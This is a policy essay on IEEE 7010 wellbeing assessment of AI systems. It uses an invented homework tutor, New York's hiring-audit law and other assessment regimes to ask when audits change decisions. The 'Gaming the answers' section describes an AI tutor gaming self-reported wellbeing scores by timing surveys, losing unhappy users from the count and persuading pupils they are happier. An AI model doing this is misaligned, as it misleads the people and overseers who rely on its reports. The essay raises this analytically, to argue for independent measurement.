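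They also propose a measure called Return on Flourishing, which divides the change in flourishing by the resources invested. The formula calculates this change by subtracting flourishing before the investment from flourishing after it. For the tutor, that would count the seasonal rise in life satisfaction as a return on the licences, even though the rise was larger in the schools without the tutor. The text avoids this problem by requiring a comparison with what would have happened otherwise.

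Ruan and colleagues then place so many restrictions on the score that it is hardly a maximand any more. They would normally approve or expand an AI system only if it meets five conditions:

- It has a positive overall return compared with what would have happened without it.
- No important dimension falls below a threshold agreed in advance.
- No substantially affected group suffers an unacceptable loss.
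- The result holds up under different weights, measures, periods and assumptions about cause.
- The system does at least as well as feasible alternatives.

In their hypothetical example, a company introduces AI that raises output by 15% and cuts errors by 12%, but the workers lose autonomy, security and meaning in their work. The company then has to redesign the system, however profitable it is. This resembles the authority's rule for the tutor. Ruan and colleagues concede that nobody has calibrated the weights or validated the framework in a field trial, and say it is not a ready-made reward function. Their five conditions are more convincing than their equation for *R*, which a developer could use without adopting any of the conditions.

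### Whose idea of a good life?

An AI that pursues its users' wellbeing may override what they want. Laukkonen and colleagues share this concern, and warn of systems that push people towards a narrow set of values while presenting this as benevolent. Their answer is to require consent, so that a person may authorise an assistant to hold them to their long-term goals, but nobody else should define those goals. A system that follows every instruction also has values built into it, and one that maximises engagement also interferes with its users.

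Consent works fairly well for an adult who chooses the coach and can dismiss it. Anderson and colleagues admit that it doesn't remove paternalism entirely, because defaults and labels still steer people. Consent also does little for users who most need a coach but stay with the flatterer. Pupils don't choose their homework tutor. Adults make such decisions for children all the time, so the authority can reasonably have the tutor stop at nine, but it has less right to decide how a child should feel about her friends.

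People also disagree substantially about what a good life is. A pupil who has an enjoyable evening is doing well if wellbeing consists of pleasant feelings, but she may be better off struggling with fractions for half an hour if it consists of developing her abilities. Laukkonen and colleagues describe further disagreements between traditions, whose ideals range from Confucian harmony to the Buddhist release from craving. They would let communities adapt AI systems to their own values, with many centres of oversight instead of one. China takes the opposite approach and legally requires generative AI to conform to the party's core socialist values.

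Local choice is preferable to having one company decide for a billion people, but it has drawbacks. Buyers could no longer compare products by a common score, and a community can be as overbearing towards its members as any company. Laukkonen and colleagues respond that systems should at least be based on values that leave room for liberty and disagreement. They acknowledge that when values directly conflict, a designer has to make a moral choice and can't avoid it through optimisation.

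Choosing weights raises the same disagreement. *The Two Genie Game* (2026) models an audit whose weights differ from the community's, and measures the difference as the angle between the two sets of weights. In its allegory, villagers tell a genie that they value honesty above all else. The genie refuses dishonest wishes but grants a greedy one. The wisher is delighted, so the genie becomes popular, and the damage to the village appears only much later.

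The authority could make this mistake with only two indicators. If the community cares equally about marks and sleep but the audit counts only marks, the angle between the two sets of weights is 45 degrees. A tutor that improves marks by 2 units and worsens sleep by 3 then scores +2 in the audit and −1 by the community's weights. The allegory shows why an honest and popular product can still be bad for the people around it, though it isn't evidence about real audits.

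One response is to ask the public. Laukkonen and colleagues describe how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had a representative sample of about 1,000 people draft principles for a language model. The model trained on these principles showed less social bias and did equally well on standard benchmarks. OpenAI has also surveyed more than a thousand people and changed some of its rules that conflicted with public opinion, though it rejected some of the participants' proposals as too risky. The company still makes the final decision in such exercises. A simpler precaution, which follows from Ruan and colleagues' fourth condition, is to recalculate the result under the weights that different groups prefer. If the tutor comes out ahead under the pupils', parents' and teachers' weights alike, there is no need to decide which group's weights are correct.

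### Gaming the answers

A system that gains from high self-reported wellbeing can raise the scores without improving anything else. A tutoring system, for example, can ask pupils how they feel just after an easy exercise. Its scores can also rise if unhappy pupils stop using it, because their low ratings are no longer counted. A system can also persuade people that they are happier than they would otherwise have thought. In that case it is hard to tell manipulation from help, since a good therapist sometimes does something similar.

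Anderson and colleagues rightly want developers to set explicit limits on manipulation during training, but this assumes that developers can detect it. It would be safer to keep the most important survey out of training. Somebody other than the supplier should choose the questions and dates, include people who have stopped using the system, and compare the answers with evidence such as sleep and unaided test results. If mood ratings collected inside an AI tutor rise from 6.5 to 8.5 while the independent survey stays flat, the ratings have probably stopped measuring what the supplier hoped.

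Ruan and colleagues, by contrast, want faster measurement. They consider surveys too slow and expensive for companies that are adopting AI quickly, so they add indicators from existing records, such as sickness absence. They note that some of these are ambiguous, since more use of support services can mean either worse health or better access. Such indicators are useful as warnings but would be risky as rewards for an AI system, which could reduce recorded absence by making it harder to report sick.

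### Wellbeing as a limit or an audit

A developer can also use wellbeing as a constraint on a system that pursues another goal. For example, the supplier could have the tutor maximise pupils' unaided test scores on the condition that average time in bed falls by less than 10 minutes. Once the tutor meets the condition, it gets no further reward for affecting sleep, so there is less pressure to fake the sleep data. The authority also only needs to agree on what is unacceptable, which is easier than agreeing on how children should live.

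Goodhart's law also applies to limits. If late exercises raise scores even slightly, a tutor under this rule will tend to use all the minutes it is allowed, so the authority should set the limit at a loss it would accept every night. A limit on the average also permits large losses for a few pupils. A tutor could keep one pupil in twenty up for an extra three hours and stay within the limit, because the average loss would be 9 minutes. The supplier therefore also needs a limit for each pupil, such as no exercises after 9 p.m., which the software can follow without waiting for a survey.

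An audit puts even less pressure on the measure. The supplier trains the tutor on something closer to its job, and the authority checks afterwards whether wellbeing has suffered. IEEE 7010's dashboard is best suited to this use. An audit can still be gamed. If the supplier sees the results after every update and keeps whichever version passes, it is selecting on the audit, and the wording of the questions will gradually shape the product. The authority could limit this by sharing the full results only once a term and withholding a few questions from the supplier. It should still tell the supplier about serious harm the same day.

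## Finding out whether organisations use the standard

When IEEE 7010 came out in 2020, Schiff and colleagues knew of no organisation that had used it. Six years later, it has one well-documented user, a research institute at an American university, and there is very little public evidence that companies use it.

"Use" can mean several things, so it helps to distinguish six levels of adoption:

1. A catalogue lists the document.
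2. Researchers or companies cite it.
3. Someone borrows parts of it for another method.
4. An organisation carries out the whole assessment on a real system.
5. A buyer or a law requires it.
6. An independent body certifies that people or organisations follow it.

The first three can happen without anyone measuring anybody's wellbeing.

### Catalogues, citations and borrowings

The document is easy to find, and IEEE provides the PDF free through its GET programme. The AI Standards Hub, a British initiative that keeps a database of AI standards, lists it, as does StandICT, a European repository. However, StandICT files it under "Web 4.0 and virtual worlds", where a school authority would not look.

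The OECD includes the standard in a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, using information from the AI Standards Hub. The catalogue has a space for use cases, but the entry, OECD's *IEEE 7010-2020*, had none in May 2026. This is weak evidence about whether organisations use the standard, because they have to submit their own cases and few people do so after finishing an assessment. A listing is also not an endorsement, since the OECD doesn't vet the tools.

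Citations are not much better evidence that organisations use the standard. *Enhanced well-being assessment as basis for the practical implementation* appeared in July 2020, two months after IEEE 7010. It presents the IEEE project as a paradigm shift, but quotes the 2017 plan to build wellbeing data into AI systems, which IEEE had already dropped. The paper's method borrows IEEE's general approach and combines assessments made before and after a system is in use. It adds two things that IEEE 7010 assessors might find useful: the resources that sustain wellbeing in future, and how costs and benefits are spread among stakeholders. The Delft researchers' Positive AI method also borrows from IEEE's approach.

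Schiff, Rakova and colleagues give a longer, hypothetical example of a company whose AI helps to restore forests by using satellite images to find where new trees would absorb the most carbon. After talking to landowners, conservationists and indigenous groups, the company adds indicators for tropical diseases, losses from natural disasters and public participation in urban planning. A real case would be more useful. One of the suggested indicators is the proportion of cities that give residents a regular say in planning, and it is hard to see how a tree-planting tool could noticeably change that.

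### An institute that has used it

The National AI Institute for Adult Learning and Online Education (AI-ALOE) is based at Georgia Tech and has funding from the US National Science Foundation. Its *AI Ethics* commits the institute to following IEEE 7010, which has 128 indicators, for all the learning technologies it develops. Once a first version or prototype exists, a small team led by Michael Hoffmann collects feedback from users and other stakeholders. This feedback can lead to changes in the technology or an end to its development.

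According to AI-ALOE's *AI ALOE Newsletter Spring 26* (2026), the team applied a "refined version" of the process to several tools between 2021 and October 2025. Its best result came from Apprentice Tutor, a tutoring tool for adults. In a first review, the team found negative effects on wellbeing and recommended changes, and the developers redesigned and re-released the tool. In follow-up interviews, the team found that the redesign had dealt with the concerns.

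This is the sequence that IEEE 7010 is supposed to produce, and it is the best evidence so far that anyone has changed a product because of the standard. But AI-ALOE is reporting its own success in its newsletter, and it doesn't specify the negative effects or give measurements from a baseline or a comparison group. Interviews can show that users have stopped complaining about something, but not how much their wellbeing changed.

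The team's work on another tool, SAMI, is more informative because it is less flattering. SAMI reads the introductions that students on online courses post about themselves, then suggests five classmates whom each student might like to meet. AI-ALOE credits it with reducing isolation. Hoffmann and Ahmadzadeh Siyahrood (2025), in *Challenges for the Design of Social AI Agents*, describe how it might do the opposite:

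- A student who forgets to opt in gets no matches, and everyone in the public forum can see this.
- An algorithm that looks for the best overall fit might give most students great matches and the rest terrible ones.
- A match may never reply.
- Students who let software arrange their friendships may not learn to do it themselves.

One older student didn't want to be "harassing random undergrads". Another was so shy that they wanted SAMI to start the conversation as well, which would presumably make the last problem worse.

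An ordinary usability test would probably have missed most of this, so SAMI is a good example of the value of talking to stakeholders. However, Hoffmann and Ahmadzadeh Siyahrood don't report how often any of these things happen. Finding out would require the later activities of IEEE 7010, including a loneliness survey with separate results for students who had no matches or bad ones.

The team has also struggled to recruit a varied group of people. Participants in its SAMI focus groups differed in gender and racial identity but in little else, and its groups for VERA, a tool for ecological modelling, were small. Its demographic survey is anonymous, which protects participants but prevents the team from linking concerns to demographic groups.

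AI-ALOE therefore belongs somewhere between the third and fourth levels. It has applied parts of IEEE 7010 to real systems repeatedly over several years, but hasn't published a full assessment with measured effects. Daniel Schiff was also at Georgia Tech when he wrote the 2020 paper on IEEE 7010 as its lead author. That may be a coincidence, but personal contact could plausibly have done more than the catalogues to spread IEEE 7010.

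### Buyers, laws and certificates

Schiff and colleagues recommended that governments adopt a process like IEEE 7010 for any AI they develop or invest in, and consider IEEE 7010 when awarding grants. Neither Canada's directive on automated decisions nor Article 27 of the EU's AI Act mentions it. The AI Act gives a legal advantage to firms that follow "harmonised" standards, but European standards bodies, not IEEE, write those.

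Buyers could still require an assessment in their contracts. IEEE's *PARs Under Development*, a committee's list of projects and publications, includes IEEE 3119-2025, a standard for procuring AI and automated decision systems. A public body that follows this standard already has a structured purchasing process, to which it could add a requirement for wellbeing data. Whether any buyer has used IEEE 7010 in this way is unknown.

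IEEE runs a certification programme for AI called CertifAIEd, whose criteria cover transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy, but not wellbeing. Wellbeing would be harder to certify because an auditor needs requirements to check, and a recommended practice mostly contains advice.

### How much the lack of evidence proves

Suppose the invented school authority carries out its full assessment of the homework tutor and publishes the results on its website as "Homework tutor: what we found". If the page doesn't mention IEEE 7010, nobody searching for users of the document will find it. A company has even less reason to publicise its assessment. It can run one, change its product and keep the report confidential. A student may also have applied the procedure in a thesis that few people have read.

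The lack of evidence is more informative for some kinds of use than for others. People get certificates to show them to others, and governments publish their laws, so if certificates for IEEE 7010 or laws that refer to it were common, somebody would probably have noticed. Contracts that mention it are harder to find, since public tender documents are scattered over thousands of websites and private contracts are usually confidential. Internal assessments leave the least trace, so a lack of published ones is only weak evidence that companies don't do them.

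The published cases are also unlikely to be typical. Firms can use good results in their marketing, but they have reason not to publish bad ones, such as a finding that a product made people lonelier. The public record therefore probably understates how many organisations have tried IEEE 7010 and overstates how favourable their results were.

Uptake still seems likely to be low. A widely used procedure tends to have consultants, training courses, conference talks and complaints. Few of these are visible for IEEE 7010, and even its supporters have so far offered more plans for using it than examples of its use.

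### IEEE's own follow-up

Schiff and colleagues wanted IEEE to set up an Industry Connections group, a forum where companies and others do research and develop tools around a standard. IEEE did so, and the group is now the Global AIS Flourishing Initiative, although IEEE's page about it still uses the name "Well-being Initiative" in one place.

IEEE's *Global Artificial Intelligence Systems (AIS) Flourishing Initiative* describes a group that plans to produce implementation guides, recommended indicators, workshops and proposals for extending IEEE 7010. Anyone may join and take part in pilot projects that test new tools. These plans are sensible, and the guides for schools and local government would suit the school authority well. But the group's site lists no completed assessment, so organisations still can't see there how others have done one.

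The second follow-up is a project called P7010.1. IEEE's *Recommended Practice for Environmental Social Governance (ESG) and Social Development Goal (SDG)* gives its purpose as helping organisations apply IEEE 7010 to their ESG and SDG commitments. ESG covers a company's environmental record, how it treats people and how it is run, which investors increasingly ask about. The SDGs are the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, although the title uses "Social". P7010.1 will recommend steps for collecting data and developing policies, and will identify well-recognised indicators without setting its own metrics.

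IEEE also expects the project to improve IEEE 7010 by "validating the design outcomes with expanded use". This means that more organisations would use the procedure, and their experience would show whether it does what its designers intended. It could also reveal which steps confuse people or cost too much. Wider use wouldn't by itself show that the indicators detect an AI system's effects, because a question can be too coarse to detect them however many organisations use it.

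The validation hasn't arrived yet. IEEE approved P7010.1 as a project on 9 November 2021 and still listed it as under development in July 2026. The project has taken longer than IEEE 7010, which went from project approval to approval of the text in two years and nine months. IEEE normally authorises a project for four years, so P7010.1 has presumably had an extension.

IEEE 7010 also needs a revision by about 2030 to stay active. The board approved it in March 2020, and IEEE moves a standard to inactive status if nobody revises it within ten years. Buyers could still require an inactive standard, but they would find it harder to justify. The original working group has no active project. If a revision took as long as the first version, it would have to start by the summer of 2027.

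IEEE has meanwhile finished narrower work on a related subject. IEEE 7014-2024 deals with *emulated empathy*, meaning AI that responds to people's emotions as if it understood them. IEEE 7014.1-2026 covers emulated empathy in general-purpose AI that acts as a partner to its user. The maker of a companion chatbot can see at once that IEEE 7014.1 is about its product, which is less obvious with a document that covers every AI system and twelve areas of life.

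### Why IEEE 7000 has done better

IEEE 7000, published in September 2021, sets out a process for dealing with ethical concerns while designing a system. It came from the same family of projects as IEEE 7010 and was published over a year later, but it has been taken up more widely. ISO adopted it in November 2022. In July 2024 the Austrian standards body launched a certificate for individuals who can show they know the method. That October the City of Vienna announced that it would use the method to improve its online portal, mein.wien, and that it aimed to get at least one certification. A training company has applied the method to new business software, and a European research project has applied it to cultured meat.

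Several differences from IEEE 7010 probably helped IEEE 7000. It is a standard in the strict sense, so it contains requirements that someone can check. The design team identifies the values at stake, ranks them and turns them into system requirements, a form engineers already use. The team can do all this before launch, without a large survey. Much of the evidence for IEEE 7010 arrives after the engineers have moved on to other work.

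IEEE 7000 also has better promoters than IEEE 7010, which has a working group of volunteers, several papers that favour it and a free PDF. Sarah Spiekermann, a professor in Vienna whose earlier book supplied the basis for the IEEE 7000 method, named it "value-based engineering" and published a handbook in 2023. Once a standards body offers courses and certificates, it and the certificate holders have an interest in persuading others to use the method.

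This evidence doesn't show that IEEE 7000 makes systems better for people. Much of it consists of announcements, and a personal certificate shows only that someone has learned the process. A city could follow the process carefully and still not know whether its residents are happier with the portal, let alone with their lives. But IEEE 7000 does show that a voluntary ethics standard can find users, so being that kind of standard doesn't by itself explain IEEE 7010's low uptake.

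### What AI laboratories do about wellbeing

The companies that build the largest AI models have started to pay attention to users' wellbeing, mostly without using the standard. In October 2025 OpenAI announced an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, with eight members from fields such as psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction. The council advises OpenAI, which remains responsible for its own decisions.

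Later that month OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to the standard safety tests it runs before releasing a model. It also estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. In December 2025 Anthropic described similar tests of how its Claude models respond to people at risk of suicide or self-harm, and whether the models flatter users.

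These tests can find dangerous answers but, like the Flourishing AI Benchmark, they grade what the model writes. The estimate of attachment comes closer to measuring the effect on people, though it relies on signs in their conversations and has no baseline from before they used ChatGPT. Neither method covers a user's family or anyone else who never talks to the chatbot.

Laboratories have occasionally done work much closer to what IEEE 7010 describes. The four-week trial of ChatGPT by MIT and OpenAI used established questionnaires, including a version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale, and surveyed the same people over time. At least one laboratory has therefore measured wellbeing with validated scales in research, but making such measurements a routine condition of releasing a product would be a larger step. The companies did not present any of this work as an application of IEEE 7010, and it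 is unclear whether their staff have ever consulted the standard.

### Why uptake is low

Schiff, Rakova and colleagues wrote in 2020 about a wider problem. More than 20 firms had published principles for responsible AI by then, and it was often unclear what the firms did differently as a result. The paper offers five explanations:

- AI affects people in more complicated ways than companies tend to assume.
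- Responsibility is divided among engineers, managers and outside advisers, so each can suppose that somebody else is dealing with it.
- Engineers and social scientists frame problems differently, and one side's answers are often too narrow while the other's are too vague to use.
- There are too many tools. One review had found 106, many without practical instructions.
- The staff who think about social effects often work apart from those who build the system.

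Most of the explanations fit IEEE 7010, although they were not based on a study of the standard, which had only just appeared. An assessment needs someone who can run a survey, someone who can change the software and a manager who will listen to both, and in many companies these people have never met. The supply of documents has not shrunk either. The IEEE list that includes P7010.1 had 33 projects under way in July 2026, among them a standard for AI that affects children and a guide to AI in education. Our school authority could reasonably wait for those two instead of using IEEE 7010.

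Schiff, Rakova and colleagues considered guidance the hardest problem for a broad assessment, because no table can match every possible harm to a remedy. They proposed developing guidance for particular sectors and types of system, which would help but depends on experience that hardly anyone has published. Organisations hesitate to use IEEE 7010 because there are few real examples to copy, and their hesitation keeps examples scarce.

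The five explanations account less well for the success of IEEE 7000, which faced the same complicated effects, divided companies and crowded market. Money and incentives seem to matter more than the list suggests. Schiff, Rakova and colleagues do discuss critics who think companies use ethical principles to reassure the public while avoiding real accountability, but they prefer a more charitable view, in which a company contains many people with mixed motives.

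That description of companies is fair, but even a well-meaning manager would find it hard to persuade colleagues to use IEEE 7010. The surveys cost money and take months. The results may be inconclusive, or may show that the product harms people, which a claimant could use as evidence in a lawsuit. Few customers are asking for the assessments. AI-ALOE has a public grant, a team whose job is to do them and no shareholders, and most companies would need some other reason to start.

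## Telling a useful assessment from a reporting ritual

An organisation that gets past these obstacles can still produce an assessment with little practical effect. If its managers want something to reassure a buyer or a journalist, a tidy report will do, even if nobody learned anything from the survey.

*The Audit Society* (1999), by the accounting professor Michael Power, explains how assessment can become a ritual. Britain had by then extended auditing from company accounts to hospitals, universities and much else, and the public expected more assurance from these audits than auditors could provide. A school's auditor can't sit through every lesson, so she checks the school's internal controls: whether it has a policy, whether staff filled in the forms and whether a manager signed them. Staff then learn to produce good forms. They may keep the paperwork separate from their real work, so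 the school passes its audit but nothing else changes. Or the audit may change their work, as when teachers neglect whatever leaves no record.

The invented school authority's assessment could easily become a ritual too. The authority could keep a folder with a tab for each of the five activities of the wellbeing impact assessment, and a reviewer might find nothing missing even though pupils were still doing fractions at 11 p.m.

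In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2019), Power argues that auditing doesn't inherently subvert value and may add to it. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), he presents the 2019 model as an answer to critics of his book. The risk that an audit becomes a ritual therefore depends on how the particular procedure works.

### Where IEEE 7010 is exposed

Six features of IEEE 7010 make a ritual easy:

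- Use is voluntary, so a firm can assess its harmless product and leave the worrying one alone.
- The organisation assesses itself, so the people who built or bought the system can write the verdict.
- It chooses and adapts its own indicators, and can avoid any that might embarrass it.
- There is no pass mark, so no result counts as a failure.
- Publication is optional, so bad results can stay in a drawer.
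- No result obliges anyone to do anything.

Other features help keep an assessment from becoming a ritual. The best protection is a baseline with a comparison group, because it can produce an unwelcome result that good writing can't hide. The dashboard records the reasons for choosing each indicator, which makes it harder to include one that merely makes the product look good. Consultation gives people a reason to check the report. A parent who complained about bedtimes in September, for example, will probably look for them there. Repeating the assessment a term later raises the same problem again, and someone may ask what was done about it.

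But these protections are recommendations too, so a firm can leave out whichever ones it finds inconvenient.

Voluntary use also makes ritual reporting less likely, because a firm that nobody has asked for an assessment has little reason to fake one. If buyers or governments start to require IEEE 7010, more organisations will use it, and more of them will do so for show.

### New York's bias audits

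New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires an assessment of software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Since July 2023, employers that use such software have had to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary on their websites and tell candidates about the tool. The penalty is between $500 and $1,500 per violation per day.

On paper, the law corrects four of the six weaknesses. The audit is compulsory, an outsider does it, the rules prescribe the measure and the employer must publish the results. But the law sets no pass mark, and under the city's guidance employers need not act on the findings, as National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* points out.

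The main measure is the *impact ratio*, one group's selection rate divided by that of the most successful group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, so the women's ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. As a rule of thumb, US federal agencies have treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination.

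In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for the audits as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes per employer (*Null Compliance*, 2024). Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit report and 13 a notice to candidates, including 11 that had posted both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

It is tempting to conclude that nearly everyone was breaking the law, but Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for finding nothing. The employer may:

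1. not use such a tool
2. not know about the law
3. have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool
4. still be waiting for an auditor
5. have an audit but keep it private
6. send notices by email or post
7. have put the documents where nobody can find them

Some of these would be violations and others wouldn't, and an outsider can't tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". They could count the employers that visibly complied, but not those that broke the law. Similarly, nobody can work out Canada's compliance rate from its published assessments.

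The third reason is probably important. The law applies only if the employer relies solely on the software's output, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring. Of the 26 employers that answered follow-up questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer in the study published an audit with a long disclaimer that the law didn't cover its tool.

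The published results were also suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that line, though the tools with published results may have been that fair. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. A bad ratio can help someone suing the employer, and a discrimination case can cost far more than the city's fine, which Wright and colleagues put at a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. Since the law set no minimum ratio, an employer with a poor result could be better off hiding the audit than publishing it.

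By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 audits in 44 reports. These covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. An industry report found that more than 98% of those companies used software to track applicants, though not all such software falls under the law. Some employers or auditors had posted a new report at the old one's web address, which erased the earlier results.

Many audits also lacked data on applicants' sex or race, which can change the result. Suppose another 20 people applied in the example above, didn't give their sex and didn't advance. If all of them were women, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 120 and the impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.67. Gerchick and colleagues found that the audited tools' impact ratios could often fall below the four-fifths line after accounting for applicants whose data was missing.

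Even this law leaves a lot of discretion to the auditor. Cen and Alur, in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), note that it doesn't specify how auditors get access to the software, what evidence they collect or how they interpret it. Auditors may leave out data from certain periods if they disclose the choice. An IEEE 7010 assessor can similarly adapt an indicator and record the change, but in both cases disclosure helps only if somebody reads it and can object.

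### What the city's enforcers missed

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported on how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, in the first two years. The audit found enforcement "ineffective", according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Enforcement depended mainly on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the responsible agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

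The agency had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, including with the auditor's independence, the data and the way companies had posted the results. The agency had a workbook for such reviews and could have asked the city's technology office for help, but it made little use of either. It had picked the 32 companies from lists of employers that had published audits, so the review could not have caught an employer that published nothing.

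Wright and colleagues thought that the agency had no power to investigate without a complaint, whereas the comptroller concluded that it had this power but rarely used it. The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and part of another, but declined to study why so few people complained or to set up a process for finding violations without complaints. Its refusal to study the lack of complaints is hard to defend, because a low number is reassuring only if people know how to complain.

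The agency has since hired more staff and become more ambitious. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) describes a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists, who could supply the missing expertise. The largest penalty it reports is a $131.5 million settlement with DoorDash over delivery workers' pay, not bias audits.

City & State (2026) reports that the comptroller criticised New York City for making some risk assessments of its own AI use voluntary and for letting agencies decide what to report about their tools. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that Connecticut has passed a law on employment software that borrows from New York's but requires notices instead of bias audits. The Connecticut law takes effect in October 2027.

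New York's experience suggests that making IEEE 7010 compulsory would not be enough. A buyer who requires an assessment should name the system in the contract, so the supplier can't later decide that the duty doesn't apply. The buyer should also receive and keep a copy of the full results, good or bad.

### Do impact assessments change decisions?

Environmental assessment has a much longer record. US federal agencies have had to assess the environmental effects of major projects since 1970, but the law doesn't make them choose the least harmful option. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the law prohibits "uninformed" decisions, not "unwise" ones. *Environmental impact assessment: Retrospect and prospect* (2007) reviewed the international evidence and concluded that assessments had a relatively weak influence on planning decisions.

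Assessment does have some influence, even if it is weak, and part of that influence is hard to see. If a developer moves a road away from a marsh before applying for permission, a count of rejected roads will miss the change. *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), political scientist Serge Taylor's study of the US Army Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service, found that assessment gave environmental specialists inside these agencies more influence. This was largely because outside groups could take a poor assessment to court, which gave the specialists leverage beyond their own arguments.

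Most evidence about human rights assessments comes from individual cases. Facebook commissioned an assessment on Myanmar and published it in November 2018, more than a year after the army's violence had driven hundreds of thousands of Rohingya out of the country. That was too late to affect the most important decisions, though it could still improve later ones. The company agreed that it hadn't done enough to stop people using its platform to incite violence. It had already started hiring more Burmese-speaking reviewers, so it is hard to tell what the assessment changed.

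### Who needs to be able to object

Taylor's finding suggests that an assessment has more effect if outsiders can challenge it. Companies usually answer to a body that can judge them, such as a regulator. Applying Taylor's idea to AI in *Taking Algorithms to Courts* (2023), Metcalf, Singh and colleagues argue that this body must in turn answer to the public, which can go to court in environmental cases. People harmed by an algorithm often can't, because they lack documents, have no recognised right to sue or can't get experts to agree on how the system works.

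Job seekers have no right to sue under New York's law. The agency's failures became public because the comptroller had the power to inspect its work. Few job seekers could have uncovered those failures by calling the hotline.

The school authority needs a small version of the same arrangement. Pupils, parents and teachers, including those at schools without the tutor, should be able to object to the findings. They need the results in plain language, a reply to their objections by a fixed date from somebody who didn't buy the tutor, and a right to take the matter to the authority's board. The girl who used to phone her friend for help must be able to say that the survey had no question about her friend. She doesn't need statistics to make that objection, and it would improve the next dashboard.

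### The case for an assessment that changes nothing

An assessment that changes no decisions may still be useful. The system may be fine, and staff may come away more aware of wellbeing, with data they can reuse and some practice in running a survey.

Despite their criticisms of New York's law, Wright and colleagues think it is most likely to improve hiring software by making employers pause, measure outcomes and discuss whether they need such tools at all. One employer told them it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in the city but still used them elsewhere. This is some evidence that the law changed behaviour, but not that hiring became fairer, since nobody has to audit human recruiters for bias.

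If assessments have these benefits, the minutes of the next project should show that staff have become more aware and raise wellbeing earlier. Somebody should also reuse the baseline data, and a second assessment should cost less than the first or find more. A comparison would provide the best evidence. A company with 12 product teams could randomly choose six to carry out an assessment. A year later, an outsider who didn't know which six were chosen could count the changes each team had made for the sake of users' wellbeing. With only 12 teams, the experiment would detect only a large difference, but the defence implies that the difference is large.

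The defence also weakens with time. If an organisation has spent five years building awareness, data and skills without changing a product, a reviewer can reasonably ask how it intends to use those skills.

### Nine signs for a reviewer

A reviewer needs evidence that is hard to produce just for the review. The best evidence is a record that staff would have created anyway if they were using the assessment, such as a dated plan or an amended contract.

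| Sign of a useful assessment | What to ask for |
|---|---|
| A decision was still open | The decision, its date, and who would make it |
| The plan came before the results | A dated copy of the plan, with the main indicator and the analysis |
| Staff can trace what people told them | Every concern raised, and what staff did about each |
| The report covers every indicator | The original dashboard, to compare with the results |
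| A comparison shows what would have happened anyway | Figures for both groups at both dates, or the reason there are none |
| The report accounts for missing people | How many people staff invited, and how many answered each time |
| The results affected the system | The software change or contract amendment, or the written reason for leaving things alone |
| Outsiders can object | The contact, the deadline for a reply, and the last objection with its answer |
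| Someone will check again | The date, budget and person responsible for the next survey |

Turning these signs into a score out of nine would be a mistake, because suppliers would soon learn to produce all nine. Some signs also matter more than others. Without a comparison, readers may learn little about the system from the figures, however well the authority consulted parents. A missing date for the next survey is a smaller fault and easy to fix.

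Here are two invented reports on the homework tutor. The first is useful:

> We had to decide whether to give the tutor to the other 10 schools in January. Pupils with the tutor lost 9 minutes in bed per school night (95% interval 3 to 15) compared with pupils at those schools. Their maths scores clearly rose. We found no clear effect on life satisfaction. Of 2,000 pupils in each group, 1,840 with the tutor and 1,870 without it answered both surveys. The supplier will close the tutor at 9 p.m. The other schools will wait until Easter, when we will survey everyone again. Some pupils feared losing touch with friends. We did not measure this, so we will add a question about it. The board's clerk will accept objections until 31 January, and the board will reply in public in February.

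The second is a ritual:

> The authority is committed to pupil wellbeing. In line with IEEE 7010, it carried out a comprehensive assessment using scientifically validated indicators and engaged a wide range of stakeholders. Life satisfaction in participating schools rose from 7.0 to 7.1, and 88% of pupils who responded found the tutor helpful. These encouraging results confirm that the tutor supports wellbeing. The authority will continue to monitor its impact and looks forward to welcoming the remaining schools in January.

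The first report shows most of the signs of a useful assessment. It names the decision, compares the two groups, counts the missing pupils, and states what will change, how readers can object and when the next survey will take place. The reviewer still has to ask for the September plan and the full list of concerns. Comparing the report with the original dashboard would show that it omits teachers' marking hours, the WHO-5 and the parents' question about arguments. There may be an innocent explanation, but the authority should publish those results too.

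Every figure in the second report could be accurate, but the authority seems to have decided before it looked at the results. It doesn't name the people it consulted or most of its indicators. It also doesn't say how many pupils responded, and 88% of 50 pupils would be much less impressive than 88% of 1,900. Nothing about the tutor will change, nobody is available to hear an objection, and the authority gives no date for its plan to "continue to monitor".

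The most serious omission is the comparison group. The authority surveyed all 20 schools, so it must have figures for the 10 that were still waiting for the tutor. If the reviewer has time for only one request, it should be for those figures, which would show that life satisfaction rose by 0.2 there.
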